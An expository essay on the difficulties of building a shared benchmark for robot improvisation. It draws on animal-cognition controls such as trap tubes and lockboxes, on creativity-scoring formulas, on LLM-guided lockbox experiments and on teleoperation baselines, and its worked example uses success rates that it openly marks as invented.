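Testers can now give a robot an unfamiliar problem without first collecting demonstrations, but they still have no shared set of such problems. A shared set is hard to design because its requirements conflict. The problems would have to be new to the robots but repeatable in other laboratories, and open to unforeseen solutions but scored the same way everywhere. They would also have to be physically demanding but fair to robots with different bodies, and varied without costing too much to run. In 2022, Gizzi and colleagues left open how to measure creativity, how to account for a robot's body, and whether a method that works in one domain also works in others. Psychologists who test animals with real apparatus have struggled with similar questions for more than a century.

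### New to the robot but repeatable elsewhere

To repeat a test, another laboratory needs to know the exact objects, positions and rules. Once these are public, developers can train on them, and the task no longer tests improvisation. Practice on similar problems also helps, even when the exact task is new. *Lockbox enrichment facilitates manipulative and cognitive activities for mice* describes mice that spent two months with 3D-printed puzzle boxes. All of them then solved a new two-step box, and they did better than mice without this practice.

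One remedy is to keep the tasks secret until the test, as DARPA did with its surprise task. Each task can then be used only once, and sometimes it does not stay secret for a whole round of testing. On RoboChallenge, for example, the developer's own computer receives the camera images, so the first trial reveals the task. Organisers could run every policy themselves, but that would exclude commercial models available only over the internet. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a task was fair. Organisers could publish the tasks afterwards, but they would then need new ones for the next round.

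AI models can write new tasks quickly, as RoboWits' mutations show, but somebody still has to build each one and check that it has a solution. The new tasks may also be easier or harder than the old ones. If last year's best robot scored 30% and this year's scores 40% on a new set, the robots may have improved or the new tasks may be easier. If last year's robot is still available, testing it on the new set would help show which.

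Printable kits would reduce the cost of building tasks. Laboratories could download and print the parts, and the organisers could keep the arrangement secret until the day of the test. However, parts from different printers may differ in fit and friction, and a kit of rigid plastic can't be used for problems that involve water, cloth or grains. Developers could also practise beforehand with the parts in many arrangements.

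### Scoring a solution that nobody expected

A test can count successes, as the survey's definition allows, but the count doesn't show how creative a solution is. A robot that floats the cube out of the cup gets the same credit as one that shakes the table until the cube bounces out. Gizzi and colleagues found no agreed measure that would distinguish the two solutions.

Tests of language models often use judges. *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (2025) defines creativity as a combination of usefulness, originality and surprise, and has an AI model rate open-ended answers on all three. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) gives judges a scale for rating the novelty of invention ideas. An idea that exactly matches a well-known technique gets at most 3. A small, obvious change to a familiar approach gets 4, a combination that would mildly surprise an expert gets 6, and a new kind of physical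 interaction gets 8.

On that scale, RoboTool's use of a hammer to pull a milk carton closer would probably score very low, since people often hook things with whatever is at hand. It could still have been new to the robot. *Creative Invention Benchmark* (Guzdial, Liao and colleagues, 2018) uses Boden's term "p-creativity" for ideas that are new to the individual, even if others have had them before. This is the kind of creativity that matters for a robot in an unfamiliar situation. A judge can't recognise it from the solution alone, because it depends on what the robot has already learned.

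Human judges are still useful because they can accept a solution that no scoring script anticipated. But they may disagree even about whether a robot succeeded, as the researchers did after watching one pour ice. Asking them whether the robot reached the goal by permitted means is probably safer than asking how creative it was.

*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for judges by fixing the answers in advance. In its 14,000 written tasks, a model has to find an unusual tool and identify the part and physical property that make it work. For example, a key can open a sealed box because its tip is rigid and sharp. Models often chose a plausible object, but performance fell by more than 60% when they also had to identify the right part and how it would work. Fixed answers make scoring consistent, but they can penalise an equally good alternative. A physical test needs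 them less, because testers can see whether a method opens the box.

### Comparing a robot with an uncreative baseline

Guzdial and colleagues proposed a way to measure creativity without having anyone rate it. Their benchmark has 2,000 computer problems in five domains: painting, an invented language, photo collages, stories and dessert recipes. In one painting problem, a program starts with only red and blue paint and earns points for matching a hidden picture of a grape. It can score fairly well with those two colors, but it must invent purple to match the picture perfectly.

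They call the best score available without inventing anything "Uncreative Max". If $N$ is the program's score and $U$ is this baseline, both on a scale from 0 to 1, then

$$\text{creativity score} = \frac{N-U}{1-U}$$

A program that only matches the baseline gets 0, and a perfect one gets 1. The weakness, as Gizzi and colleagues point out, is that somebody has to construct the baseline separately for each domain, and it varies widely:

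| Domain | Uncreative baseline | Creativity score for a raw score of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Photo collages | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Painting | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Invented language | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Dessert recipes | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Stories | 0.45 | 0.82 |

In painting, a blank canvas gets 0.70 because much of the hidden picture is white. Guzdial and colleagues' best search program had a creativity score of 0.81 for stories and −0.91 for painting, so an average over the five domains would describe it poorly. The measure also covers only creativity that combines existing knowledge.

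The measure would be even harder to use with robots. If a robot knows only how to pour and the cup is fixed to the table, its uncreative baseline is zero, and the formula gives its success rate. A robot with long, thin fingers can take the cube straight out, so its baseline is 1 and the formula would divide by zero. For robots between these extremes, the tester would need to know what each one could already do. Using the formula also means attributing any success above the baseline to creativity, but a robot's improvement could come from a steadier grip.

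### The trap tube and its controls

Animal researchers use control conditions to tell whether an animal succeeded through understanding or habit. In the trap-tube task, food lies inside a transparent horizontal tube, next to a hole above a trap. The animal has to push or pull the food out with a stick. If it moves the food the wrong way, the food falls into the trap.

An animal may succeed by learning to move food away from anything that looks like a trap. To check this, researchers turn the tube over so that the trap points upwards and does nothing. *Reasoning and Generalization in RL* reports that most chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and New Caledonian crows that had learned the task still avoided the harmless trap, which suggests that they had learned to recognise the trap without learning how it worked.

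Avoiding a harmless trap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the animal loses nothing by doing so. *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances* notes that adult humans have also failed critical controls in trap-tube experiments, and that small changes to the apparatus have had large effects. The paper uses a different task, in which birds drop objects into a tube of water to raise floating food. This task allows fairer comparisons between species because none of them does this in the wild.

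A better control penalizes the wrong habit. *Inhibitory Control, but Not Prolonged Object-Related Experience Appears to Affect Physical Problem-Solving* describes a version for dogs in which the tube has a working trap on one side and a similar-looking but harmless one on the other. A dog that relies on appearance alone can't tell which side is safe and often loses the food.

An animal may choose an exit out of habit, regardless of where the trap is. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, each orangutan had 18 attempts, with the correct exit on the left in half of them and on the right in the rest. An animal that always chose the same side would get nine right, below the pass mark of more than 60%. However, an animal that guessed at random would get at least 11 right, and so pass, about one time in four. A robot test with a choice between two options would have the same weakness.

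Wenke and colleagues simulated a trap tube on a 12-by-12 grid. A program learned by trial and error to move a tool so that the food left the tube through an exit. With an extra reward for exploring, it learned the original task in all five training runs, but it then failed every altered version except where the alteration happened to leave the task unchanged. After training on a mixture of alterations, it solved 24% of tasks from that mixture, but only 2% of tasks that changed just shapes and positions, and none that changed just the objects' colours. The program clearly failed to generalise, but the experiment did not test physical skill, because the grid has no friction and the program never has to grip anything firmly.

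### Lockboxes for cockatoos and robots

A lockbox is a puzzle with several locks that block one another, so the solver has to open them in the right order. *Explorative Learning and Functional Inferences on a Five-Step Means-Means-End Problem* (Auersperg, Kacelnik and von Bayern, 2013) tested ten Goffin's cockatoos, a species of small parrot, with a piece of cashew behind a window with five locks: a pin, a screw, a bolt, a wheel and a bar. One bird, Pipin, opened all five without help in under 100 minutes. Five others succeeded after watching another bird, starting with fewer locks, or both.

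Auersperg and colleagues then tested the birds with one lock missing from the box. Whichever lock was missing, the birds were more likely than chance to start with the lock that now mattered. A bird acting from habit would have started at the beginning of the usual sequence, even if those locks no longer blocked anything. The researchers also cut out the middle of some locks, so that they still touched their neighbours but no longer blocked them. The birds correctly went straight to the bar when the wheel was disabled, but they wrongly did the same when the screw was disabled. They seem to have understood only part of the mechanism.

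*Mechanical problem solving in Goffin's cockatoos* (Baum, Roessler and colleagues, 2024) separated the performance of three birds into engagement with the box, motor skill and choice of action. The researchers measured choice of action by dividing a bird's total number of touches by the number that landed on the part it needed to move. A value of 1 is perfect, and a value of 4 means one touch in four was useful. The same ratio could be calculated from videos of a robot to help distinguish one that keeps reaching for the wrong part from one that reaches for the right part and fumbles.

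Robots have opened real lockboxes too. Li, Zenkri and colleagues (2024), in *A Biologically Inspired Design Principle for Building Robust Robotic Systems*, used a Franka arm with a soft hand at the Technical University of Berlin. The box was a wooden panel with sliding bars and levers. The robot found their handles with a wrist camera and wiggled each one to see whether it would move. It chose what to try next using a method based on how people solve simulated lockboxes.

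The basic system opened a box with four moving parts in only 3 of 10 trials, mainly because it gripped the handles badly. When the robot first moved its camera to get a better view of each handle, it succeeded in 9 of 10 with the same planning method. The original 30% therefore greatly understated the system's reasoning ability. In simulation, where nothing had to be gripped, the same planner opened every box with up to seven moving parts. A program trained by trial and error opened 3.2% of the seven-part boxes.

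In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) let o1, an older OpenAI model, choose which part this robot should move. o1 succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, whether it received ordinary images, images with depth measurements or an exact description of each part's position. The method based on human behaviour succeeded every time. A difference of two trials in ten could easily be chance, but both methods used the same arm. Since that arm could open the box, the robot's body alone can't explain o1's failures.

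The exact description didn't help o1, which took 15 moves to reach its 80% success rate with the description and 11 with ordinary images. Zenkri and Brock investigated this in a simulated lockbox with GPT-4o. When they told the model the wrong result for 40% of its moves, its success rate rose from 23% to about 66%. The errors seem to have stopped it from repeating the same sequence of moves. A robot with worse vision could therefore score higher on a physical test without reasoning any better.

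Lockboxes test exploration more than improvisation. The Berlin robot had to discover how each part moved and the order in which to move them, but it didn't have to find a new use for any object. A methodical search will eventually find the order. A box with several openings comes closer to testing improvisation. *Challenges and advanced concepts for the assessment of learning and memory function*, a review of tests for mice, explains that the tester can block the method an animal has learned and see whether it finds another. This is a physical counterpart to RoboWits' pivots, and it needs only one piece of apparatus.

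### Fair to different bodies but physically demanding

Gizzi and colleagues use a tightly closed jar to show that the right solution depends on the robot. Baxter, which has two arms, could hold the jar with one hand and prise the lid open with a knife in the other. Sawyer has only one arm, so it might run the jar under hot water or break it. If there is no tap and the rules forbid breaking anything, Sawyer may have no solution. The tester's choice of objects and rules therefore affects which robot can appear creative.

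Giving every object a large handle would make the test fairer but would remove much of the physical difficulty that justifies using real robots. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart, 2020) describes the same conflict. One set of 16 tasks for primates includes raking in food with a stick. Of the non-human primates tested, only great apes passed, probably because monkeys and lemurs have a less precise grip. Macaws failed too, probably because they have a longer upper beak and a less muscular tongue than Goffin's cockatoos, which use sticks well.

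Researchers often rebuild the apparatus to suit the animal. Dogs tilt the trap tube with handles, and *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes a version in which parrots push a container along a table with their beaks. But a small change can make a task easier. Schubiger and colleagues report that apes did better on the trap tube when they could pull the food towards them instead of only pushing it. If a dog using handles does better than a monkey using a stick, the difference in their scores may be due to the handles.

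Testers can also leave the apparatus unchanged and have a person operate each robot remotely, seeing only what its cameras show and using its arms and grippers. If the operator can solve the task, the robot's body is good enough for it. Lin and colleagues did this in simulation by having people steer the RoboWits robot through a sample of its tasks.

The main objection is that remote control can be awkward. An operator may have no sense of touch or may see the images with a delay, which could make a capable robot look limited. A program might also manage movements too precise for a human operator. An operator's failure is therefore only weak evidence that the robot's body can't do the task, though success is good evidence that it can. Every laboratory would also need the same interface and equally well-trained operators.

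### A retrieval task worked through

Suppose a block lies at the back of a deep shelf, too far away for either of two robots to reach. One robot has a single arm with broad, stiff fingers. The other has two arms with slim fingertips. The same general-purpose model controls both, and it starts every trial without any memory of earlier ones. The task has three variants:

- **Long rake:** the robot can pull the block out with a rake.
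- **Cloth under the block:** the rake is now too short, but the block stands on a cloth whose edge hangs over the front of the shelf, so the robot can pull the cloth.
- **Cloth short of the block:** the long rake is back, and the cloth now ends just in front of the block, so pulling it does nothing.

The last variant is a control like those in the animal experiments. A robot that has learned to pull any cloth it sees will solve the middle variant and fail this one, while a robot that always picks up the rake will do the reverse.

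The operator knows the solution beforehand, because the baseline should measure the robot's body and not the person's ingenuity. The following success rates are invented, with 40 trials for each figure:

| Variant | Broad fingers: operator | Broad fingers: AI model | Slim fingers: operator | Slim fingers: AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long rake | 90% | 80% | 95% | 85% |
| Cloth under the block | 20% | 10% | 90% | 15% |
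| Cloth short of the block | 90% | 35% | 95% | 40% |

When the cloth is under the block, the model does about equally badly with both robots. Only the operator's results distinguish the two failures. With broad fingers, even an operator who knows the solution succeeds only 20% of the time, probably because the fingers can't grip the edge of the cloth. The model's 10% success rate is therefore weak evidence about its reasoning. With slim fingers, the operator succeeds 90% of the time, so the robot's body can't explain most of the model's failures.

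The model may still have failed for either of two reasons: it didn't think of pulling the cloth, or it tried and lacked the skill. To find out which, the testers can run another 40 trials in which they tell it to pull the cloth. Suppose its success rate with slim fingers then rises to 75%. Of the original gap of 75 percentage points between the model and the operator, about 60 would come from not finding the solution and 15 from poor control. If the hint made no difference, a lack of skill would be the more likely explanation.

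The control variant needs no hint because it requires the same movement as the long-rake variant. Adding a useless cloth lowers the model's success rate by 45 points on both robots but doesn't change the operator's. This suggests that the drop comes from the model's choices, and the videos should show the model pulling the cloth.

Dividing the model's success rate by the operator's would give a misleading score. With the cloth under the block, the model would score 50% with broad fingers and 17% with slim ones, so it would seem to reason better in the less suitable body. It would be safer to score only the tasks on which an operator succeeds at least, say, 80% of the time. But robots with different bodies would then have different sets of scored tasks, and their results would be directly comparable only on the tasks they share.

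### Varied but affordable

The example needs 520 trials, including those with the hint. At five minutes each, they would take about 43 hours for one problem and one model. Testing twenty problems this way would take nearly 870 hours. Tests of later models could reuse the operator's results, but only while the robots and objects stayed the same.

Testers could cover a wider range of problems by running fewer trials of each. That range matters because Gizzi and colleagues found that researchers had hardly tested whether methods work across domains. But each new domain needs its own objects, safety rules and criteria for success. Testers would also have to try out the problems first to find a suitable difficulty.

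Tasks of the wrong difficulty may have hidden differences between species in the animal tests. On the set of 16 tasks, monkeys and lemurs scored about as well as great apes overall. Schubiger and colleagues think this is probably because many of the tasks were too easy to reveal differences, while the stick task was too hard for every primate except the great apes. Parrots scored no better than chance on most of the tasks, although they had passed similar ones in other experiments. The average score on a general test for robots could easily depend more on the tasks' difficulty and format than on the robots' abilities.

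### The case for narrower tests

These difficulties are a reason to prefer several separate tests to one general one. Guzdial and colleagues say that creativity is too poorly defined for any benchmark, so they chose to measure one aspect of it. Good controls are also easier to design for a narrow test. The lockbox experiments were informative because researchers could change a single lock, grip or camera view and see the effect. Similar experiments on twenty unrelated problems would be far more expensive.

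Another proposal is to run most trials in simulation and check some of them on a robot. In a small example of this, Zenkri and Brock noticed an unexpected result in 30 physical trials, then investigated it in 210 simulated trials that would have been slow to run on the robot arm. The simulated trials used a lockbox without handles to grip and a different AI model, so Zenkri and Brock call the results evidence for a plausible explanation, not proof. This approach suits tests of reasoning better than tests of levering or scooping, because simulated contact is unreliable.

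Physical checks would also have to include solutions that failed in the simulator. If testers check only the successes, they will catch solutions that work only because of a simulator fault, but they will miss solutions that would work on a real robot and that the simulator wrongly rejected. These wrong rejections may be just as important in tests of improvisation, because an unusual method is more likely to depend on something the simulator leaves out.

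Narrow tests seem more practical at present because testers can build and check them one at a time. But developers can train for each one, so a robot could do well on lockboxes, trap tubes and shelves without being able to handle anything else. Adding a few unannounced problems from other domains each year would help expose this. There would be too few of these problems to rank the robots, but repeated failures would show that good scores on the narrow tests didn't carry over to other domains.
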